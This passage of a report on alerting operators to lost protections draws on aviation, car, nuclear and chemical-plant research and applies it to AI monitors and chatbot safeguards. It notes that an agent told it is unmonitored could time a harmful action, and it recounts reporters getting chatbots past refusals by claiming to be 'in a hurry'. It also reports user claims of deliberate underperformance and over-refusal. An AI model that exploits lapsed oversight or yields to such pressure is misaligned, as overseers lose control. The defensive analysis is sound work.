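The graded messages contain more information than the on-off alarm, but the students did not do significantly better with them at 70% or 80% reliability. At 90%, they did worse than with the on-off alarm and worse than the aid alone. If they made both kinds of error equally often, their score corresponds to judging about 82% of bags correctly, compared with 90% for the aid.

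One possible reason is that students whose aid was right 90% of the time had little practice with the middle levels, which appeared on only 16 of every 100 bags, compared with 64 at the lowest reliability. The doubt these levels signalled may also have encouraged students to overrule good advice. But there were only six students at each reliability, so the result needs repeating. The task also differed from much of the earlier work because students could inspect every bag and had no second task to attend to.

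Two warning levels are probably enough for a loss of protection, provided the driver has a different action to take at each one. For example, the warnings could be "Camera view worsening: watch the road" and "Camera view lost: take over". A warning such as "Camera view 60% reliable" leaves the driver to work out what to do.

### Showing an automated car's uncertainty

A display of an automated car's confidence is a continuous, graded alarm. It gives the driver a chance to prepare before the car signals that it needs help.

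In 2013, Swedish researchers had 59 people ride through snow in a driving simulator and gave some of them a display of how well the car could cope. Those with the display looked away from the road more, but took over faster when they needed to. They also trusted the car less. A German study published the same year tested a simple symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. Drivers who saw the symbol had more time left before a collision when the automation failed, but they trusted the car more than drivers without it did.

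Both experiments found that the display improved takeovers, but their findings on trust conflict. Either change in trust could be healthy, since a driver may trust a car less after learning that it performs poorly in snow, or more after finding that it signals when it is performing poorly. The takeover is the better measure because it shows whether the driver acted in time.

In a British driving simulator experiment in 2019, a display showed the automation's uncertainty as a heartbeat with a number beside it while people worked on a visual search task. Takeovers were safer with the display, but it increased people's workload and made them worse at the search task. A driver who has to keep watching a gauge benefits less from automation, so a signal that the driver can notice without looking, such as a change in the seat's vibration, may work better.

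In all three experiments, the car was simulated, so the researchers could raise its uncertainty at the right moments. A real car has to estimate its own uncertainty, and NHTSA's investigation of Tesla suggests this can be hard. If glare blinds the camera but the estimated uncertainty stays low, the display will show high confidence, which could be worse than having no display.

### When the failure does not look like the exercise

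An announcement also has to work on somebody who is not expecting it. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes how Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented as in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies were presented in an unfamiliar form. Geven's explanation was that routine drills leave out recognising the emergency.

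That experiment varied both how the emergency looked and whether pilots expected it. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) isolated the effect of surprise. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from stalls, then faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once by surprise, in varying order. For the surprise stall, they believed they were starting an experiment on illusions of movement, and the researchers asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles just as a tailwind cut their airspeed by 75 knots. The pilots had significantly more difficulty following the recovery procedure when surprised, although they had practised it minutes earlier.

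In its work on startle and surprise, EASA warns that a pilot may abandon a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind. The alert should therefore include the first step of the procedure. A surprised pilot has less to remember when the alert is "Airspeed unreliable: set pitch and thrust" than when it is only "Airspeed unreliable".

Less predictable training also helps, within limits. In another simulator experiment, 20 airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures for about half an hour. Ten knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times. The other ten practised them in mixed order, with varied timing and wind, without knowing which would come first. All 20 then faced a new combination of the two failures. Nine pilots in the varied group landed on the runway, compared with two in the predictable group. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control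 in flight.

The same pilots also faced a sensor fault that neither group had practised. After take-off, the displayed airspeed gradually fell further below the true speed, with no message. Pilots who identified the fault took about two minutes on average, and varied practice made no significant difference. So practising one family of failures in many forms did not produce a general skill at spotting bad readings. A message identifying the airspeed reading as faulty could have saved much of that time. The groups were small, and because the tests came straight after the practice, the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

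### Sound, colour, vibration and timing

Each channel reaches people in a different way, and an urgent alert normally needs more than one.

| Channel | Strength | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | Reaches someone who is looking elsewhere | Other sounds can drown it out, and it leaves no record |
| Light or text | Can stay on and carry detail | Works only if the person looks |
| Vibration | Works in a noisy cabin | Carries little detail, and a wheel can't reach a driver whose hands are off it |

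In cars and aircraft, a red alert usually means act now, and an amber one means be aware and perhaps act soon. Losing a protection often warrants amber because no danger has appeared yet, but it warrants red if the person has to take over immediately. That is why Tesla's change from a red alert with a chime to a silent yellow one matters.

An early alert gives people more time but is more often wrong. Suppose an automated car is approaching a fog bank that may blind its cameras, and the driver needs eight seconds to take over. Fifteen seconds before the fog, the car's prediction that it will lose sight of the road is right 40% of the time. Three seconds before, it is right 95% of the time, but an alert at that point would come five seconds too late.

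The car can give a quiet amber notice to look up at 15 seconds, then make a firm takeover request at eight seconds if the view has not improved. Six in ten of the early notices will be false, but each requires only a glance, and the driver can check it against the fog outside. A loud takeover request at 15 seconds would be false just as often, and drivers would soon learn to wait.

One failed sensor can set off an alarm in every function that uses it. If six functions each play a two-second spoken message in turn, the last ends after 12 seconds, and the person may think that six things have broken. A better design groups the messages under their shared cause and plays the most urgent first. On Air France 447, an altitude alert sounded for most of the time when the crew most needed to diagnose the problem.

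Designers can also hold back minor messages at critical moments, as airliners do during take-off. This works only if designers correctly predict which messages are minor. A held-back message should appear later, because the fault that caused it may still be present.

### What FMVSS 127 requires

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 covers automatic emergency braking (AEB) in American cars and other light vehicles. The text in force, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires the braking system to continuously detect its own malfunctions, including a loss of performance caused only by a blocked sensor. The system must show the driver a telltale (an indicator light or symbol) when it detects a malfunction or when it adjusts its own performance so that it will no longer meet the standard.

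When it issued the rule, NHTSA (2024) decided that a driver mainly needs to know whether the braking system works, so the telltale does not have to name the failed part. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, wanted the notice to include instructions, such as to clean the sensor. NHTSA replied that a driver doesn't need these while the car is moving, and that the owner's manual could cover them.

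NHTSA is right about a moving car, but a car could show the directions once it is parked. Otherwise, a driver may go for weeks without the brakes' protection when wiping off some mud could restore it. The rule also does not require the notice to cover what still works or how long the driver can safely keep driving.

If snow covers a sensor and the system can no longer meet the standard, the system must show the driver the telltale. It doesn't have to do so if snow makes the road slippery but the system has not adjusted itself, even though the car will take longer to stop. Carmakers had argued that the original wording would produce too many notices, a reasonable worry given the research on false alarms. The drawback is that an unlit telltale does not mean the brakes will prevent a crash in the current conditions.

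The rule specifies the crash warning in much more detail than the notice that the warning has failed. A crash warning must sound at 800 hertz or higher, with 6 to 12 pulses a second, at 15 to 30 decibels above the cabin noise. The car must also turn down its other audio and show a steady red symbol near the driver's line of sight. Manufacturers can choose the style of the malfunction telltale, and no sound is required. However, NHTSA warned against using the crash-warning symbol for both purposes, because a driver could not tell whether to brake or get the car repaired.

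A warning light is useful only if the system detects the fault. IIHS gave NHTSA two examples of cars that displayed no warning, one with a radar knocked out of alignment in a crash and one with a camera left crooked after a windscreen replacement. The 2024 rule did not list the failures NHTSA would test.

The current compliance date for automatic emergency braking is 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The delay is not final, although the title of NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, implies that it is. The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment. The proposal would also add procedures to verify that a system can detect a malfunction and alert the driver. *Feds Want to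 Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary.

### Alerts from AI monitors

When a car's braking system fails, the driver is the obvious person to tell. An AI monitor may have to notify a user, an on-call engineer or another program, and each needs a different message.

| Recipient | What the notice should contain | What can go wrong |
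| --- | --- | --- |
| User | Which actions will wait, which will run unchecked, and what to do | The user clicks past it |
| On-call engineer | What failed, when, and which sessions ran unchecked | It arrives among hundreds of false alerts |
| Another program | A status separate from the verdict, with an expiry time | The program treats "not checked" as "nothing found" |

A good message to the user of a coding agent might be "Command checks are down. File edits still work. Commands will wait for your approval. Next retry in five minutes." It describes the lost protection but not the part that failed, because the user can't repair a classifier. An engineer does need to know which part failed, since command checks could be down because of an expired login token, an overloaded server or a truncated transcript, which need different repairs.

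The research on false alarms probably carries over to both people, because it concerns human behaviour and real failures are rare here too. Suppose an engineer watches 50 health checks that each give one false alert a week, and one real failure occurs each month. Fewer than 0.5% of the alerts are real, far below the levels at which laboratory participants began to ignore alerts. The engineer's phone should ring only for a failure that persists after an automatic retry and affects high-risk actions. The other alerts can go into a daily list.

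Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts fits this pattern, because testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. But those prompts were requests to approve an action. No published experiment appears to have tested whether users notice, understand or act on a message that an AI monitor has stopped working.

Some of the benefit of checkable evidence should carry over to alerts about lost protection. A developer can inspect a command or a list of changed files before approving it. But nobody can tell from a probe's score alone that a model update has shifted it, so an alert about that fault should include the probe's results on known test cases.

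Graded alerts are riskier to adopt for a safety monitor. Zhou told the students how reliable the aid was, and the aid's messages matched that figure. The models in Hu's moderation tests were overconfident, so content that a monitor rates "80% likely to be safe" might be much less likely to be safe. Until a monitor's scores are calibrated on the traffic it is handling, a plain "not checked" is less misleading than a percentage.

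The research on takeovers and surprise is the hardest to apply to AI agents. A driver has seconds to respond, but an agent's user may return after three hours to find that the monitor failed in the first hour. That user needs a list of what the agent did while unmonitored, which a car display doesn't have to provide. Engineers who practise for outages might benefit from varied, unannounced exercises, as the pilots did, but this also needs testing with AI monitors.

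Research on people reveals little about how to notify a program, because programs don't get tired or startled. A program needs an unambiguous status and a rule for each value the status can take. The agent that the monitor guards is a special case. If it is told that nobody is checking its commands, it could use that information to time a harmful action, and so could an attacker who has planted instructions in the material it reads. A user trying to get around the filter could also take advantage of such a notice. An AI system may therefore need to tell the agent only which actions are unavailable and send the reason to the engineer, whereas there is no reason to hide a failed sensor from a car's driver.

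## How can operators know which protections are still active?

An alert marks a change, so it helps only people present when the change happens. If a lorry's speed limiter fails at noon and a chime sounds, a driver who takes over at one o'clock won't have heard it. That driver needs a status display, which continuously shows the protection's current state.

A status display works only if people look at it and understand it. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from research on mode confusion in aircraft.

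### What pilots knew about their automation

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a mode error as doing what suits one mode while the device is in another. They use "mode awareness" for the ability to track an automated system's behaviour and anticipate what it will do next. Mode awareness is hardest to maintain when the system changes mode without a command, for instance to keep the aircraft within safe limits. A safety layer that enters a degraded mode after a fault also changes mode without a command.

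The researchers had 20 airline pilots fly an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown the type in service, and six were finishing their training on it. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. At that speed the autothrottle is still pushing the thrust levers forward, so a pilot who pulls the levers back must also disconnect the autothrottle, or the levers will advance again. Sixteen of the 20 left out the disconnection. Only five predicted both of the main mode indications that appear during the take-off run.

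Later in the flight, the researchers cut off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope pointer and the flight director bars vanished from the main display, while the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. The only warning flag appeared on a standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the main display. Sarter and Woods conclude that "cueing by absence" may be a poor way to indicate a fault.

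The pilots handled routine tasks well, and describing an abandoned take-off is different from performing one. Two of the 16 said they would hold the levers back by hand. But experience in service had not removed the gaps in the pilots' knowledge. Some had been unaware of these gaps, and one commented afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

Sarter and Woods also discuss the 1990 crash of an airliner at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, and this put the aircraft into a descent mode with the engines at idle. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

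### Do people look at mode displays?

In a later simulator study, researchers tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour flight. The pilots watched basic values such as speed and altitude much more than the indications of what the automation was doing. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Sometimes they looked at the mode display without working out what it meant for the aircraft.

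A crew that rarely looks at the mode display may still know which mode the autopilot is in. An eye-tracking experiment published in 2006 also found that crews relied little on the display, but they had various other ways of following the autopilot. Two pilots may also catch each other's mistakes. Jarvis (2017) recorded the eye movements of 17 Boeing 737 crews and notes, in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, that very little earlier research had looked at how crews monitor together.

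*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, attributes mode problems to three causes: people misidentify the current mode, don't understand how it behaves, or can't predict what the system will do next. A display that shows only the mode's name helps with the first. On Air France 447, one copilot called out "alternate law", but the pilot flying may not have understood what it implied. "Stall protection off" would have been more useful. Better labels are only part of the solution, though. Sarter's *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks* lists inadequate mental models of the automation, along with poor feedback, among the main causes of mode errors.

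Drivers have similar trouble. In a 2019 IIHS study, 80 people watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes that could steer within its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. Half first had a short introduction to the dashboard symbols. Most of the others struggled to understand why the lane-centring was inactive, and many who had the introduction also got the reason wrong. Watching a video is easier than driving, so people may do worse on the road.

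In a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users of driver-assistance systems, 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise and 42% of those with Tesla's Autopilot said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. Neither system makes a car self-driving. Even an accurate "active" light would not correct this misunderstanding, because it shows that the system is on but not what the driver still has to do.

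### How nuclear plants display a bypass

A bypass deliberately suspends a protection, usually so that someone can test or repair it. In the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, closed valves blocked the emergency water supply to the steam generators, and the operators took about eight minutes to discover this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) afterwards required plants to indicate automatically whether their safety systems are bypassed or operable.

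NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.47 calls for an automatic control-room display of which safety systems are out of service. Operators must also be able to switch on each indication by hand, to show a bypass that the equipment can't detect. NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* dates the guide's first version to May 1973, and NRC's *Notice of Issuance of Regulatory Guide* (2010) announced a revision.

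The guide's most useful idea is that the display must account for dependencies between systems. According to Bagchi, Gupta and Mandava (1985), in *The Design Of A Bypassed And Inoperable Status Monitoring System*, the display has to cover the protection system, the systems that support it and the systems it controls. Suppose a technician shuts off the cooling water to an emergency pump's motor. The pump has no fault and would pass an electrical test, but it would soon overheat if it ran. A display that follows the guide marks the whole emergency cooling train as inoperable, so operators don't have to remember which pumps depend on which water supply.

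NRC's *Bypassed and Inoperable Status Indication for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems* (1984), a letter to the owner of the River Bend plant, describes the requirement's scope as protections that are bypassed or deliberately made inoperable. But people also disable protections by accident. On 13 March 1993, a technician at the Maine Yankee plant restarted a control processor to clear some alarms. The next day an engineer found that the restart had disabled the diverse scram system, a backup means of shutting down the reactor. Staff restored it by 16 March.

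It is hard to establish how well the displays work overall. NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* found no issues with the guide, but that finding doesn't measure how often the displays have prevented a mistake.

### Permits, time limits and substitute measures

Chemical plants and refineries rely more on paperwork. IEC 61511, the international standard for their safety instrumented systems, requires them to authorise, indicate and log every bypass. The plant may keep running during a bypass only if substitute measures reduce the risk enough.

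Suppose a storage tank has a trip that closes the inlet valve when the level gets too high, and an engineer needs to replace its sensor. A good permit would record:

- who approved the bypass, and why;
- the hazard that is now uncovered, which is an overflow;
- the substitute, such as a worker who watches a separate gauge while the tank fills at half speed;
- the time at which the permit expires;
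- the test that must succeed before the trip counts as working again.

The substitute must not depend on the sensor under repair. Filling at half speed doubles the time the worker has to react.

The time limit matters because a bypass can quickly exceed the downtime a trip's design allows. A trip designed to allow one failure in 100 demands is out of action for an average of about 88 hours a year (1% of 8,760). A single four-day bypass adds 96 hours, more than doubling the total.

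The best evidence about lapses in protection comes from accidents. On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. Permits existed for the maintenance, but the night shift knew only about other work on the pump, not about the missing valve. When a second pump stopped, they tried to start the first, and the resulting leak led to an explosion and fires that killed 167 people. The platform's fire pumps did not start automatically because the crew had set them to manual to protect divers in the water.

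At the Buncefield fuel depot near London in December 2005, a gauge stuck and a petrol tank overflowed. An independent high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it could not work because someone had left off the padlock that held its test lever in the operating position. This effectively bypassed the switch, but nobody had intended it, so the bypass would not have appeared in any permit or log. Operators could have found it only by testing the switch as installed.

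Accidents are a biased sample, since nobody investigates the many bypasses that end without trouble. They show how permits fail, but not how often.

### Did Claude's election safeguards apply?

AI protections vary more than a reactor's. Some are part of the model, some are part of the company's own app, and others depend on settings each customer chooses, so two products can use the same model with different protections.

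A dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026 shows how hard it is to establish which protections were active. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit, commissioned tests of seven chatbots on questions that voters ask. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's voting answers and a tenth of ChatGPT's were wrong or outdated.

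McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported on the study for NPR, the American public radio network. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. Part of the research had used Anthropic's API, through which developers connect their own software to a model. IFPG responded that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them comparable.

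Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes several of these protections, and they do not all apply in the same places.

| Protection | Where it applies | In a developer's own application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training to treat political views evenly | In the model | Present |
| Written instructions on neutrality | Every conversation on Claude.ai | Only if the developer adds some |
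| A banner that links to official voting information | Claude.ai | Only if the developer builds one |
| Web search for recent facts | Wherever it is enabled | Only if the developer enables it |

Anthropic's explanation and IFPG's finding are both plausible. The banner adds a link but doesn't correct a wrong date in the answer, and instructions on neutrality have little to do with deadlines. Web search is the protection most likely to prevent an outdated answer. If it was on in both places or off in both, the results could be similar even though other safeguards differed. The comparable error rates show that moving to the web made little difference to accuracy, but they don't show which protections were running.

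An enabled protection may still do nothing on a given question. In Anthropic's tests, two Claude models used web search on 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms, so they answered the other 8% and 5% without it. To settle the dispute, someone would need records showing the interface and instructions used for each answer, and whether search was available and used. Neither side appears to have published such records.

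A similar dispute arose in 2024, when companies told journalists that tests through the API had missed the safeguards on their chatbots. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports how the public versions answered six of the same questions. Meta's and Google's chatbots behaved as promised. ChatGPT and Claude gave some better answers than before, but neither directed the reporters to the voting-information site that its maker had chosen. Anthropic had announced this safeguard before users had it, and said "a couple of bugs" had delayed the change.

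A protection can also work on the first attempt and fail soon after. NPR asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for, and all five declined at first. According to Bot Mutiny, the reporters got around most of the refusals by writing that the user was "in a hurry", and four of the five chatbots supplied lists of candidates after two or three prompts. A status check that sent only one question would have marked the protection as active in all five.

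The number of people who rely on such a protection can rise quickly. In a week analysed in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting. On Election Day the share was over 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). A company that tests its safeguards only when it announces them may not discover a gap until usage peaks.

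A list of running checks would not show limits trained into the model. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, reports that some users believed Claude was deliberately undermining their machine-learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade such answers while serving them, but that it had limited some AI research skills when training Claude Fable 5.2. A user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether a trained limit, a filter or an ordinary mistake caused it. A complete account of a product's protections must therefore include the model version and any deliberate limits on it.

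### One broken log and four protections

Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's online shop. A log stream carries a record of the agent's commands, results and spending to the company's other systems. The stream stops at 14:00. The table shows the state of the agent's four protections at 14:10.

| Protection | Inputs it needs | State at 14:10 | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox that limits files and network addresses | A fixed list of rules on the agent's computer | Active | It uses nothing from the log |
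| Classifier that checks commands | The proposed command, directly from the agent's software, and earlier results from the log | Degraded | It can judge single commands but not a harmful series |
| Daily spending cap | The day's total, from the log | Bypassed | It blocked every purchase, so an engineer switched it off until 15:00 |
| Scanner that stops passwords leaving the company | Outgoing traffic, directly from the network | Unknown | It may be working, but its health reports travel through the log |

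Protections whose status is unknown need their own label, because losing a protection calls for a different response than losing the evidence about it. For example, if the log for a password scanner is down, an engineer can test the scanner by sending a fake password through it. If the scanner blocks the password, the engineer can change its label from "unknown" to "active" even though the log is still down.

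A status panel that showed the last state it had received would wrongly show all four protections as active at 14:10. To prevent this, each status needs an expiry time. If the scanner reports every 30 seconds and its status expires after 90, the panel will change it to unknown by 14:01:30.

The list of inputs lets software find every protection that a fault affects, as the nuclear guide's rule on supporting systems does. Operators can also use the list to spot a possible common-cause failure before it happens. Here, the classifier, the spending cap and the scanner's health reports all depend on the log, so the company might send the health reports by another route.

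Even a correct table of protections can leave out a hazard that none of them covers. Suppose the agent makes 20 unnecessary purchases of £40 each. The classifier approves each one, and the cap that would have limited the total is off. The panel should therefore also list the hazards that no protection now covers, in this case "total spending". The cap the engineer bypassed should have a substitute that doesn't need the log, such as a £200 limit set with the company's bank.

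### Long lists, wrong displays and attackers

The pilot studies support the objection that operators will ignore a status display. A company with 12 protections on five products, each with three interfaces, has 180 entries to watch. Showing only the exceptions makes the list short enough to read, but an empty list could then mean either that everything is working or that the panel has crashed, so operators would again have to notice a failure from a missing signal. The panel should show when it last completed its checks, and go visibly blank or turn red if it stops.

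Software can also act on the status directly. If deleting customer records requires both the sandbox and the classifier to be active, the system can hold deletions whenever either is inactive, even if no one reads the panel. This is probably the better approach for the riskiest actions. But an error in the status can then block work or permit something dangerous, so the status has to be more reliable than one that only informs people.

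Status displays can be wrong. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, but its light went out because the light showed the command to close rather than the valve's position. It took the operators more than two hours to realise that the valve was open. An AI panel that reads "filter on" from a settings file has the same flaw, because it shows the setting rather than whether the filter is running.

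The system that carries the warnings can fail too. At another American nuclear plant, an operator mistyped a command, and the computer that fed the overhead alarm panels stopped sending data to them while it waited for more input. The staff took 90 minutes to recognise the problem.

Testing the protection's effect is the best remedy, and frequent tests greatly reduce the time a failure goes unnoticed. If a protection fails silently about once in 1,000 days and operators test it every T days, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average, so the protection is down without anyone knowing for about T/2,000 of the time. That is 1.5% with monthly tests and 0.05% with daily tests. These figures assume that the test detects every failure, which a single polite question about candidates would not have done for the chatbots.

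The objection that a list of gaps helps attackers is stronger for temporary faults than for permanent differences between products. Companies should publish which safeguards apply to the API and which apply only to their own apps, so that developers can add what is missing. Attackers can learn much of this by experiment anyway, as NPR's reporters did with a few prompts. But a public notice that a filter has just gone down gives attackers a target for as long as the fault lasts. A company can instead notify only its customers' administrators, hold the riskiest actions until the filter is repaired, and then publish the details. Outsiders checking the company's record would have to wait, but they would still get the dates and a list of what went unchecked.
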